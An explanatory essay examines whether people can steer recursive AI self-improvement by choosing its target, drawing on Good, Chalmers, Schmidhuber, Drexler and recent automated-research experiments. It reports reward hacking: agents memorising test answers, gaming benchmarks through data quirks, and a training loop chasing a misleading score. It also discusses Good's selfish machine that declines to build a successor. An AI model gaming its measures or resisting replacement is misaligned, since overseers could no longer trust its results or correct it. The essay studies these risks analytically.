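# Can humans choose what a self-improving AI gets better at?

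## What it means to set the target of a self-improving AI

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine ability caused by AI systems designing better AI systems. It happens through recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build a better AI, which then helps build the next one. In a common picture of this process, people say what the AI should get better at, and the AI works out how. Saying what the AI should get better at can mean several different things, and a person can succeed at one of them while failing at the others.

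The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who expected humans to build the first ultraintelligent machine and ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones (*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reproduces this short argument in full. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the repetition is only implicit in Good's text. In the repeated process, a first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at AI research as well as at other things.

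Good does not specify what the later machines are better at. He does not need to, because a machine that beats humans at everything also beats them at designing machines. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) was more specific. He suggested teaching a machine its own construction and asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine", which makes cost and size the target. He expected an explosion in science to follow, with medicine making giant strides every month, so he was already assuming that progress on cost and size would bring progress on much else.

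Good also distinguished a machine's goals from its abilities. He wrote that the machines had to be properly "motivated" and that a selfish one might not wish to design its own replacement. In that case, he would have let it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. By 1965 he had made this worry a condition, writing that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humans need make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

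### From one machine to a loop

The modern version of the argument doesn't require a machine that starts out ultraintelligent or one that rewrites itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive improvement as a feedback process that can run through a whole research system of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers. Ord uses the term just as broadly, to cover both an AI that edits its own files and one that builds an entirely new system, with humans doing anything from almost all of the work to none of it. By that standard, recursive improvement is already happening. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase as of May 2026. The essay distinguishes a future in which humans still set research directions and judge results from one in which AI systems build their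 own successors and people mostly provide oversight.

It is unsettled how much of the work humans can do before a process no longer counts as recursive self-improvement. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes a working group on the conditions for going ahead with it, whose members soon found that they had to be clearer about the term. Does it still apply if people do some of the steps, only supply more hardware, or only approve the AI's proposals? These roles give people very different amounts of control over the direction of improvement. Supplying hardware mostly affects the pace. Approving proposals gives people a veto, though Conitzer worries that they will stop understanding what they approve and let the process run because the AI argues that it is safe.

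In the most extreme case, humans do none of this. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a forecast by Jack Clark of Anthropic that, by the end of 2028, there will more likely than not be an AI that can be told "Make a better version of yourself" and will then do so on its own. The instruction again leaves "better" undefined, so the definition has to come from somewhere else.

To see where it gets filled in, it helps to write the loop down. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of the field, express one turn of it as

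$$X^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}\left(X^{(k)};\ \Phi^{(k)}\right)$$

where $X^{(k)}$ is the thing undergoing modification at version $k$, $\Phi^{(k)}$ is the feedback on it, and $\mathcal{I}^{(k)}$ is the improver, meaning whatever proposes, tests, selects and applies changes. In words, the next version of the thing equals the improver applied to the current version and the feedback.

One example is a coding agent, which is a language model with software that lets it read files and write and run code. Its owners tell it to raise its pass rate on a set of programming tests. Here $X$ could be the agent's own code, $\Phi$ the record of which tests it failed and how, and $\mathcal{I}$ the agent itself, which suggests an edit, plus a rule for deciding whether to keep the result. One turn produces a slightly different agent, which becomes the new $X$.

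In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that edits its own code. The system tests each edited version on coding benchmarks and keeps an archive of versions that later ones can build on. One benchmark, SWE-bench, gives a model a real codebase and a bug report, then runs the project's own tests on the fix. On SWE-bench, the agent began at 20.0% and reached 50.0%. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, its score went up from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues chose the benchmarks, while the agent came up with the changes to its code, including better editing tools and a peer-review step. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a later system with a reported score of 78.3% on a 60-task version of SWE-bench, but that system used a different underlying model, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

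### Where people can put a choice in

The equation has no term for the target skill, the ability that people want the process to improve. (Liu and colleagues call $X$ the "evolution target", but they mean the object that changes.) If the owners want a better programmer, they can influence the loop only through the equation's three terms.

Humans can decide what a self-improving AI may modify. Liu and colleagues list five possibilities: an agent's outputs, its underlying model, its harness (the workflows, tools, memory and control code around the model), the environment it works in, and the improver. This choice limits what can change. An agent that may edit only its harness keeps the same model even if its test scores rise or fall, whereas retraining the model can affect its behavior on any task.

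People can decide what counts as feedback. They can judge the results themselves, leave it to the environment, as when code passes or fails a test, or give the job to another AI. Liu and colleagues also describe a fourth arrangement, in which the criteria change as the system gains experience, so people choose only the starting criteria. Most of what people want from the loop has to be expressed through this feedback. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) define self-improvement so that "better" always means better according to some evaluator. They warn that the categories in their survey of 1,250 papers cover what a system improves and who validates the improvement but take the objective as given, so they can't be used to tell whether the criterion is still the right one. For example, an accurate test could show that a coding agent has become excellent at repairing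 a library, even if everyone has stopped using that library.

People can also decide who or what does the improving. The superscript on $\mathcal{I}$ lets the improver change from one turn to the next. With a fixed improver, the loop repeatedly optimises under a rule that somebody wrote. If the improver changes too, a rule that people set at the first turn may no longer apply at the fiftieth. Liu and colleagues reserve the term recursive self-improvement for loops in which the improver changes, and they stress that a better agent need not be a better improver. The evidence that improvers get better is mixed so far. They cite a system called MetaRSI-v1, which gained 7.2 points in its second round with a revised improver and 4.9 without the revision, from the same starting point and on the same budget. A test of another system, AIDE², compared a research agent that the loop had discovered with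 the original improver. The runs ended at about 0.780 and 0.782, too close to show which improver was better. In nearly all the papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed, an automatic signal drives the loop, but humans still audit the output.

### Four things people call the goal

Saying that the coding agent's goal is to pass more tests could mean any of four things. The target skill is what the owners hoped the agent would get better at, presumably writing software that works and that other people can maintain. The measure is the score they use to judge whether the skill has improved, here the pass rate. The training signal is what changes the system during improvement, for instance a reward each time an attempt passes a test. The system's goals are whatever the resulting agent pursues. Having goals in this last sense need not imply having feelings; Good remarked in 1962 that homing missiles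 behave as if they had motives.

The most visible mismatch is between the skill and the measure. Suppose a task asks for a function that reads dates, and the tests try twelve dates. An agent can pass by storing the twelve answers, which raises its pass rate without making it any better at handling dates. *SpecBench* (2026) measures this mismatch. Coding agents develop software against tests they can see and are then scored on hidden tests. The visible score minus the hidden score is what *SpecBench* calls the reward hacking gap, and it grows as the tasks get more complex.

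Code can also pass its tests without cheating and still fall short of what people wanted. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes. The Decoder reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. The maintainers' judgments were also noisy. They accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had actually merged, and METR scores the AI against that baseline. Some tests are also too strict, according to OpenAI. They check for one particular fix, so a sound solution that takes another approach may fail.

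The difference between the measure and the training signal is easier to miss, since the same tests often serve for both. Suppose each task has ten tests. The measure counts a task only if all ten pass, while the training signal gives one point per test passed. Version A of the agent passes every test on half the tasks and none on the rest, so its pass rate is 50% and it averages 5 points per task. Version B passes nine tests on every task, so it averages 9 points and training pushes the agent towards it, even though its pass rate is zero.

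Chen and colleagues describe a similar problem in a real loop. A-Evolve-Training ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks with no human in the loop. Partway through, candidates were reaching record highs on its internal development score without improving on an outside test. The system detected the mismatch and began to treat the misleading score as evidence against a candidate. It finished eighth of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard. The recovery depended on having an outside score for comparison, and people had fixed the objective beforehand.

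The system's goals are harder to determine, because they may not affect any score. Two agents can have identical pass rates even if one aims to write working code and the other aims to pass the tests. They behave the same way as long as writing working code is the easiest way to pass, but differently if both are allowed to edit the test files. A third agent might pursue something that nobody trained for, like Good's selfish machine, which can design a successor but has a reason not to. Conitzer quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote in 2019 that researchers were "only just beginning to get a handle" on analysing even the simplest real decision-making systems. Conitzer is not sure that they can analyse them much better in 2026.

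### The argument that people are in control

No single source sets out the full case for thinking that people can steer an intelligence explosion by choosing its target. A reconstruction would go like this:

1. A self-improving process needs a standard of improvement, and people can supply it.
2. The skill they choose can drive the loop, or a loop that something else drives can carry it along.
3. The choice predicts which other abilities grow.
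4. The measure captures what people want.
5. The resulting system pursues the target.
6. The target survives self-modification.
7. People can check the target and change it in time.

Therefore people control where the explosion goes.

The consequences depend on which premise is false. If premise 2 is false of some skill, the loop stalls and there is no explosion to steer, which is hardly dangerous. Programming looks like a good candidate for driving an explosion, since the agent is partly a program, and skill at chess looks like a poor one. If premise 3 is false, the explosion happens and the coding agent becomes a better programmer, but it also becomes other things that its owners did not foresee. Premises 4 to 6 concern whether the people's wish carries over into the measure, from there into the system's goals, and from one version of the system to the next. If any of these three premises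 is false, the pass rate could still climb as before.

Strictly speaking, the argument has more premises than it needs. If the first six held perfectly, people would have nothing to correct unless they changed their minds. If premise 7 held firmly enough, faults in premises 3 to 6 would matter much less, because the owners could notice that their agent had begun to store answers and could then write better tests. But premise 7 depends on the others. People need some measure that shows a fault before they can notice it, and they can replace the target only if the system goes along with the replacement, which is roughly what Good meant by "docile". They also have to do both within a few generation times, Ord's term for the time that one pass through the loop takes.

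## People supply the goal and the system finds the method

Premise 1 is that a self-improving process needs a standard of improvement and that people can supply it. The clearest example of both claims is a machine that is still mostly theoretical. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite all of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite serves a goal somebody gave it at the start.

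### A machine that proves its own improvements

The goal takes the form of a utility function, which assigns a number to each situation according to how good it is. Schmidhuber's main example is expected future reward:

$$u(s, Env) = E_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the machine's internal state, $Env$ is the state of its surroundings, $r(\tau)$ is the reward it receives at step $\tau$, and $T$ is the last step before it stops. $E_{\mu}$ is an average over the ways the surroundings might respond, weighted by how likely they are. Utility is the total reward the machine is expected to receive from now until it stops. A user who cares about something else, such as performance in the worst case, can write a different function, as long as it is formal.

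The machine then works as follows:

1. It starts with an ordinary, probably mediocre program for doing its task, and a second program that searches for proofs. It also holds a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the utility function.
2. The proof searcher generates pairs, each made up of a candidate rewrite and an attempted proof about it.
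3. A proof counts only if it ends in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem. This is a statement that switching to the rewrite at a given time has higher utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search.
4. Once the machine has such a proof, it hands control to the rewrite, which may replace anything in the software, including the proof searcher. Even a rewrite that altered the goal would first have to score higher by the old one.

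Suppose one subroutine of the proof searcher would use 100,000 steps over the rest of the machine's life, and a rewrite that takes 1,000 steps would make the subroutine twice as fast. The machine only has to prove that using 1,000 steps to save 50,000 leaves it better off. It doesn't have to calculate its expected reward with and without the rewrite.

Schmidhuber's theorem shows that, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine adopts has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. In that sense, the machine won't jump at a small improvement and miss a larger one. Before it switches, it must prove that switching now is better than continuing to search, and the value of continuing to search already includes every better rewrite the searcher might find later.

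This is about as strong as the case for premise 1 can get. The user writes down $u$ and doesn't choose the method, and every change the machine makes to itself serves $u$. But the theorem covers only the rewrites that the machine adopts, and it may never adopt any. By Gödel's incompleteness results, a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove, so the machine can't prove that some good rewrites are good, even with unlimited computing power. A real machine will also miss every improvement whose proof requires more time or memory than it has.

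The Gödel machine has probably been little used because time and memory are limited. Schmidhuber can describe simple environments where the proofs are short. But to prove something useful about an edit to a large language model, a machine would need axioms for how billions of numerical settings produce behavior and how users and other software respond to it. Nobody has those axioms. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that edits its own code, uses benchmark tests instead of proofs. Tests are far easier to get than proofs, but a good result on a sample of tasks doesn't guarantee a good result on other tasks.

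Users can direct a Gödel machine's unlimited self-modification if they can state exactly what they want, but stating it is hard too. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine earns the most reward by pressing a lever over and over, and it can quickly prove that it should abandon its preparations and start pressing. That is correct according to its utility function, but the theorem would not help a user who wanted the lever pressed only when necessary. A pass rate on programming tests is easy to write as a formula, but nobody has written a formula for whether other people can maintain the software.

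### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) thinks that people won't have to write one formula for one machine, because improvement won't take place inside one machine. AI gets better through research and development, a set of loosely connected tasks such as inventing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. Developers can automate these one at a time, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. As they automate more of them, AI tools speed up the work that produces the next tools, and Drexler sees no obvious limit to how fast this could go. The process could produce an agent that rewrites itself, which might be dangerous, but it doesn't need one to run.

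The process produces a collection of services, which are systems that each do a task for a client, such as translation. For Drexler, general intelligence is the ability of the whole collection to develop a new service when somebody asks for one. People therefore supply many separate goals, and each can be limited, for example to translating one document by a set deadline and at a set cost. Drexler also points out that AI systems can stop learning once they are in use, so people can run the same version they tested. A company that wanted better programming tools could have one service that suggests edits, another that writes tests and another that looks for bugs, without any of them having a plan for the company's software as a whole.

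Drexler gives a historical example in a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*. Researchers once had to work out by hand, for each family of neural networks, the calculus that determines how training should adjust the network. Software such as Theano then automated this work, which let many more people take up deep learning. Theano did not improve itself, but it sped up the research that led to better tools.

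The worry is that people will build general agents anyway because they are more useful or cheaper. A business owner might rather tell one agent to make money than have somebody combine and supervise many separate services. One general system could also cost less to build than hundreds of narrow ones. And a single agent with information about the whole situation might react faster than a group of services, and speed matters in trading and in war.

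Drexler replies that drawing a boundary around a complicated system doesn't make its contents simpler. An agent capable of open-ended AI development would need all the functions of the separate services, and its builders would also have to integrate them tightly and make the result act on its own. He sees no performance gain that would justify the extra work. He concedes that the need for speed in markets and on battlefields creates reasons to hand tactical control to machines, but strategic decisions usually leave time for people to weigh advice, so the pressure to hand those over is weaker. He also accepts that people will want some AI systems that plan and act in the world.

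Large language models have weakened the part of this reply about cost, because they turned out to be general first and specialised afterwards. The same model can translate, program and design experiments, depending on its instructions. The part about organisation has held up better. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* treats language models as flexible parts of a wider research process, in which coordinating the tools is one more task. Laboratories now use a mixture of the two approaches, with separate roles that are often filled by copies of one general model. People can still set a limited goal for each role, but the limit comes from the instructions and permissions, and the model itself can do much more than the role requires.

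### Experiments in which people fixed the goal

Anthropic describes its own engineering in almost the same words as premise 1, writing that "humans supply the goal, but they no longer need to supply the method." In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation, and Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible. This took about two hours, while a person would normally have needed two or three days.

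Anthropic also makes a more controlled comparison by giving every new model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times over the starting code. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

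The figure of 52 depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. Comparing models with each other and with people is more informative, because everyone starts from the same code. The test also suits AI well, because the goal is a single number, the checks are automatic and an attempt takes little time. The result is good evidence that AI can find methods once people have set a goal of that kind. Some outsiders distrust the broader claims that Anthropic makes with results like this one. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who says the big AI companies are boarding a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement.

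A harder test is an open research problem. In weak-to-strong supervision, a weaker model has to train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people trying to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher model with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The teacher labels a set of examples, making plenty of mistakes, and the student has to learn the task without ever seeing the correct labels. The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

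$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, a student that reaches 67% has recovered about 23% of the gap between them, and one that reaches 89% has recovered about 97%.

Those percentages match the actual results. On a task of predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four kinds of method from earlier papers and recovered 23%. Nine Claude agents then recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000. People had chosen the problem, the data and the scoring, while the agents proposed the ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum.

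The comparison is somewhat lopsided because the two researchers were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit as many attempts as they liked. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training setup, it gained only half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect their way of drawing on the model's knowledge was too crude, but they also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models the agents worked with.

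The agents did much better when people started each one on a different research direction; without that, they converged on a few approaches. But in preliminary trials, the agents did worse when people prescribed a workflow. Both findings bear directly on the division of labor in premise 1.

Wen and colleagues had to set the goal carefully. They had also prepared tasks in which the student judges solutions to math and coding problems. On the math task, the agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. On the coding task, they worked out which AI model had written each solution and which models tended to be correct. Either trick raises the score without teaching anyone how a weak model can supervise a strong one. The researchers therefore limited the search for new methods to the chat task, which was harder to game. They expect designing evaluations to replace having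 ideas as the bottleneck in this kind of research.

### Ten goals at once

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied a similar system to ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). For each fault, a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed ways to train the model, tested each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and shared their findings with each other.

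Chen, Wen and Kirchner scored the agents with a formula that kept them from succeeding by neglecting any one benchmark. Each fault had three to five benchmarks. The score on each benchmark was the fraction of the distance to a perfect result that the new training closed, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores. For three benchmarks, that is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. A method that closes 80% of the distance on two benchmarks and none on the third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, math or following instructions.

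The agents made progress on all ten faults, and their top methods also beat the untrained model on benchmarks the agents had never seen. When the researchers gave the agents only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over to unseen ones. Much of the success is therefore due to the people who assembled the benchmarks.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't regard this as a direct contest. The humans submitted an idea and never saw how well it worked, whereas the agents could try again, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of it is luck. Chen, Wen and Kirchner take the result as support for a division of labor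 in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. This is a modest form of what others call human-AI co-improvement.

The researchers also tested whether people should supply more than the goal. In 30 runs, the agents had to start from a human researcher's idea, though they could drop it later. In another 30, they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. In the earlier weak-to-strong project, by contrast, starting directions helped a lot. The agents in the later study may have needed them less because they ran on a newer model and began with a survey of the literature. The experiment didn't test whether human ideas are useful in general, since both groups had read the same human-written papers.

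One trial came closer to an AI improving its own successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. An automated audit scored each attempt on all ten faults. The best attempt scored 65%, against 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, and used only about 2,400 examples. A model had done most of the work of bringing a stronger one close to a standard that people had set. But that standard covered only the ten faults, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner say explicitly that the result doesn't extend to alignment as a whole. If a new fault appears and nobody has built a benchmark for it, the agents have nothing to work towards.

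### Will people go on choosing the goals?

Premise 1 requires only that people can set the standard, so it could remain true even if AI systems became better at choosing what to work on. But companies would then have a reason to let the systems choose, and anyone who gives an instruction like "Make a better version of yourself" already comes close to doing that.

Choosing goals is also a matter of degree. Anthropic compares the tasks its staff receive as they gain experience. A new employee might have to fix a broken export button, a more experienced one might have to find out why the network slows down under heavy load, and a senior one might have to decide what the team should build next quarter. At each level, the person has to define more of the goal. Anthropic reports that Claude still falls well short of people on tasks at the senior level.

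To see whether the gap is closing, Anthropic looked at 129 moments in real work sessions where a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%.

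Anthropic picked moments when the human's choice had room for improvement, so these numbers don't mean that Claude has better judgment than the researchers. On a separate set of 127 moments when the human's next move had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The increase from 51% to 64% is more meaningful than either figure alone, though the judge was also a Claude model. All of these comparisons were about the next step in an investigation that a person had already decided to carry out.

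Anthropic adds that research could speed up a great deal even if AI never learns to choose good problems. People would set the direction and the AI would do everything else. Premise 1 would then hold in its plainest form, but each human decision would direct far more work than before, and the AI would do more work toward a poorly chosen goal before anyone reviewed it.

Judging whole projects is closer to choosing goals than picking a next step is, and models do it badly. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then built a test of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher clearly and confidently preferred one of the two. They estimate that other experienced researchers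 would agree with that preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Every other model they tested scored between about 40% and 60%, the range in which random guessing would usually fall.

Users have noticed a related weakness in a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as able to solve extremely hard problems while struggling to work out what the user wanted it to do. Judging research proposals is a different task, but both depend on recognising a goal that nobody has fully spelled out.

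The models may have scored low on the proposals partly because they gave a lot of weight to how well each one answered its research question. Their instructions, like the researchers', were not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. A system that people have trained to do what they ask may be bad at judging whether they asked for the right thing, though 18 pairs are too few to settle this.

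*IdeaTaste* (2026) complicates the idea that humans are good at ends and AI at means, because it found that models came closer to human researchers on the general direction of research than on how to pursue it. The study gave six models the literature of four research fields up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers published in those fields in 2026. The models often took up the same tasks and methods as the human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches, and expert reviewers thought the AI proposals fell furthest behind the human papers in their chances of success. However, following a field's direction is easier than setting one, because much of that direction is already visible in the literature.

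Models can also learn some of a particular person's taste. *TIGER* (2026) trained models on individual researchers' ratings of ideas, then tested whether the models could predict which of two ideas the same person would prefer. For two PhD researchers, the predictions were right 77% and 80% of the time. Models trained on ratings from other AI systems were right only 46% to 67% of the time for the same two people. If this works for more than two people, a company could let a model of its senior researchers' preferences choose what to improve next. The standard would still come from people, but indirectly, and it would reflect what they thought when they gave the ratings. The company would also have to decide whose ratings to use, because researchers often disagree. Baig and colleagues found that one researcher's preference matched another's just 53% of the time before they had the researchers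 discuss the proposals and kept only the confident judgments.

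## Which abilities can drive an intelligence explosion

Premise 2 is that the skill people choose can drive the self-improvement loop or improve through a loop driven by something else. The premise includes the second possibility because some skills, such as chess, can't drive the loop but can still benefit from it. An engine that beats every grandmaster can't build a better engine, because it can only choose moves. But a coding agent that improves its own code could also write stronger chess engines, even if it played chess badly itself.

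The philosopher Chalmers (2010) made this difference precise in *The Singularity*. Good had argued from intelligence in general. Many researchers doubt that intelligence is a single thing or can be compared between humans and machines, so Chalmers also wrote a version of the argument that relies only on specific abilities that some systems have more of than others.

### A skill that builds more of itself

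Chalmers gives every system a positive score for each ability, with higher scores for greater ability. If $G(x)$ is system $x$'s score for programming, then $G'(x)$ is the highest $G$ of any system that $x$ can create. An engineer who writes mediocre code but could build an excellent coding agent has a low $G$ and a high $G'$.

Let $H$ be an ability that people care about, such as skill at medical research. It can depend on $G$ in two ways:

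- $G$ strictly tracks $H$ if, whenever $G(a) > G(b)$, it is also true that $H(a)/H(b) \geq G(a)/G(b)$. A system with twice as much $G$ as another has at least twice as much $H$.
- $G$ loosely tracks $H$ if, for every level $y$ of $H$, there is a level $x$ of $G$ such that every system with $G$ above $x$ has $H$ above $y$. Enough $G$ brings any amount of $H$, though a small rise in $H$ may take an enormous rise in $G$.

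A capacity $G$ is self-amplifying if it meets two conditions. First, humans must be able to create a system with more $G$ than they have. Second, in the line of systems that follows, any increase in $G$ must bring at least a proportional increase in the ability to create systems with $G$. For programming skill, this means a programmer who is 10% better must be able to create programmers that are at least 10% better. Chess skill fails the second condition, because a strong chess engine is no more able to create engines than a weak one.

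Chalmers then proves that a self-amplifying $G$ grows without limit and takes $H$ with it:

1. Call humans $AI_0$. They can create $AI_1$, which has $\delta$ times as much $G$ as they do, where $\delta$ is greater than 1.
2. Since $G$ strictly tracks $G'$, $G'(AI_1) \geq \delta\, G'(AI_0)$. Humans were able to create $AI_1$, so $G'(AI_0)$ is at least $G(AI_1)$. Therefore $G'(AI_1) \geq \delta\, G(AI_1)$, which means that $AI_1$ can create an $AI_2$ with at least $\delta$ times its own $G$.
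3. The same reasoning applies to $AI_2$ and every later system, so $G(AI_n) \geq \delta^n\, G(AI_0)$. This eventually passes any number.
4. If $G$ loosely tracks $H$, each level of $H$ is certain once $G$ is high enough, and $G$ will get that high.

The proof is about what the systems are able to create, so Chalmers adds the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops them from using that ability.

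Suppose humans have a $G$ of 1 and each AI generation has 10% more than the last. $G$ then rises 100-fold in 49 generations. If $G$ strictly tracks $H$, $H$ has also risen at least 100-fold by then. But if $G$ tracks $H$ only loosely, with $H = 1 + \log_{10} G$, then $H$ gains just one point each time $G$ grows tenfold. $H$ is about 3 after 49 generations and doesn't reach 100 until $G$ reaches $10^{99}$, after about 2,392 generations. If a generation took a month, $G$ would rise 100-fold in about four years and $H$ in about 200. The proof covers both strict and loose tracking, but a 100-fold rise that takes 200 years is hardly an explosion.

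Some of this depends on the choice of scale. Chalmers points out that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. The slow $H$ above could even be the same ability as $G$, scored differently. He therefore limits the argument to measures that roughly fit people's ordinary sense of how much more intelligent one system is than another.

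Chalmers also shows that the argument works with weaker assumptions. $G$ only has to correlate loosely with the ability to create systems with $H$, even if it doesn't raise $H$ in the same system, so a coding agent that plays chess badly could still lead to systems that play it superbly. In his own example, being a better designer probably doesn't make a system happier, but it might help the system design happy ones. Two abilities can also amplify each other, so that high levels of both lead to higher levels of each. And $G$ doesn't have to grow forever. If people want 100 times as much $H$, and this takes 1,000 times as much $G$, then 73 generations of 10% growth are enough.

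### What can stop the growth

Chalmers summarises his analysis as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity", using "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion. Any of these three conditions can fail to hold.

A structural obstacle means that no interesting ability amplifies itself. Humans might already be close to the highest possible intelligence, though Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only just arrived there. Humans might also be unable to create anything better than themselves, but he doubts this because they seem able to do so, at least in programming. The obstacle he takes most seriously is diminishing returns. If the first generation gains 10% and the gain halves with each generation after that, $G$ never rises more than about 21% above where it started, and almost all of that rise comes in the first four generations.

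How quickly the gains shrink matters a lot. If they went 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, with the $n$th gain equal to 10% divided by $n$, $G$ would have no upper limit, but it would take more than 600 generations to double. Strictly speaking, neither case is self-amplifying, and this one shows that $G$ can grow without limit but far too slowly to count as an explosion.

Chalmers expects returns not to diminish, at least for a while. He thinks humans who are 10% more able would probably make all sorts of breakthroughs, so the next gain could be well over 10%. He says the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. He adds that even if intelligence grows only a little, a large increase in speed would have some of the same effects.

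With a correlation obstacle, $G$ explodes but $H$ doesn't. Programming ability might improve greatly without a matching improvement in the ability to solve social problems or make peace. Some abilities, such as predicting the numbers in a fair lottery, can't improve with $G$ at all. Chalmers regards the amount of correlation as an open question, but suspects that enough abilities will improve with $G$ to make an explosion interesting.

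A manifestation obstacle stops systems from using an ability they have. War, an energy shortage or a ban could do this. The AI systems might also decline to create successors, like Good's selfish machine, or people might design them to decline. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was a lack of motivation, or a motive to prevent it.

For premise 2, this means that people can name any $H$, but they can't make a skill self-amplifying just by choosing it. A company that wants better chess, medicine or translation has to find some self-amplifying $G$ and hope that the skill it wants improves with it.

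### Whether any single ability qualifies

Fodor (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, objects that the usual argument works only because the meaning of "intelligence" changes partway through. He finds three meanings in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*: the ability to do most of the cognitive tasks that humans do, a single quantity rather like IQ, and skill at prediction and planning. Under the first meaning, a machine that outdoes people at all cognitive tasks must also be better at building AI, because building AI is one of those tasks. The next step, that intelligence grows in proportion to its current level, requires the second meaning.

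Fodor thinks Bostrom faces a dilemma. If intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, there may be no single variable to put into an equation for growth. If it is a single quantity, it makes sense to talk about its growth, but a machine could have a lot of it and still be useless at building AI. For example, people can easily imagine a machine that passes IQ tests but can't design anything.

Chalmers's version avoids part of this objection, since it isn't stated in terms of intelligence and needs only one ability that amplifies itself. It also allows several abilities to grow together. But Fodor's second point still applies, because designing AI may depend on "a host of associated but distinct abilities", which must each improve by the right amount relative to the others. Calling the whole collection $G$ wouldn't make it improve smoothly. An AI that became ten times better at writing code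 but no better at choosing experiments might create a successor only slightly better than itself.

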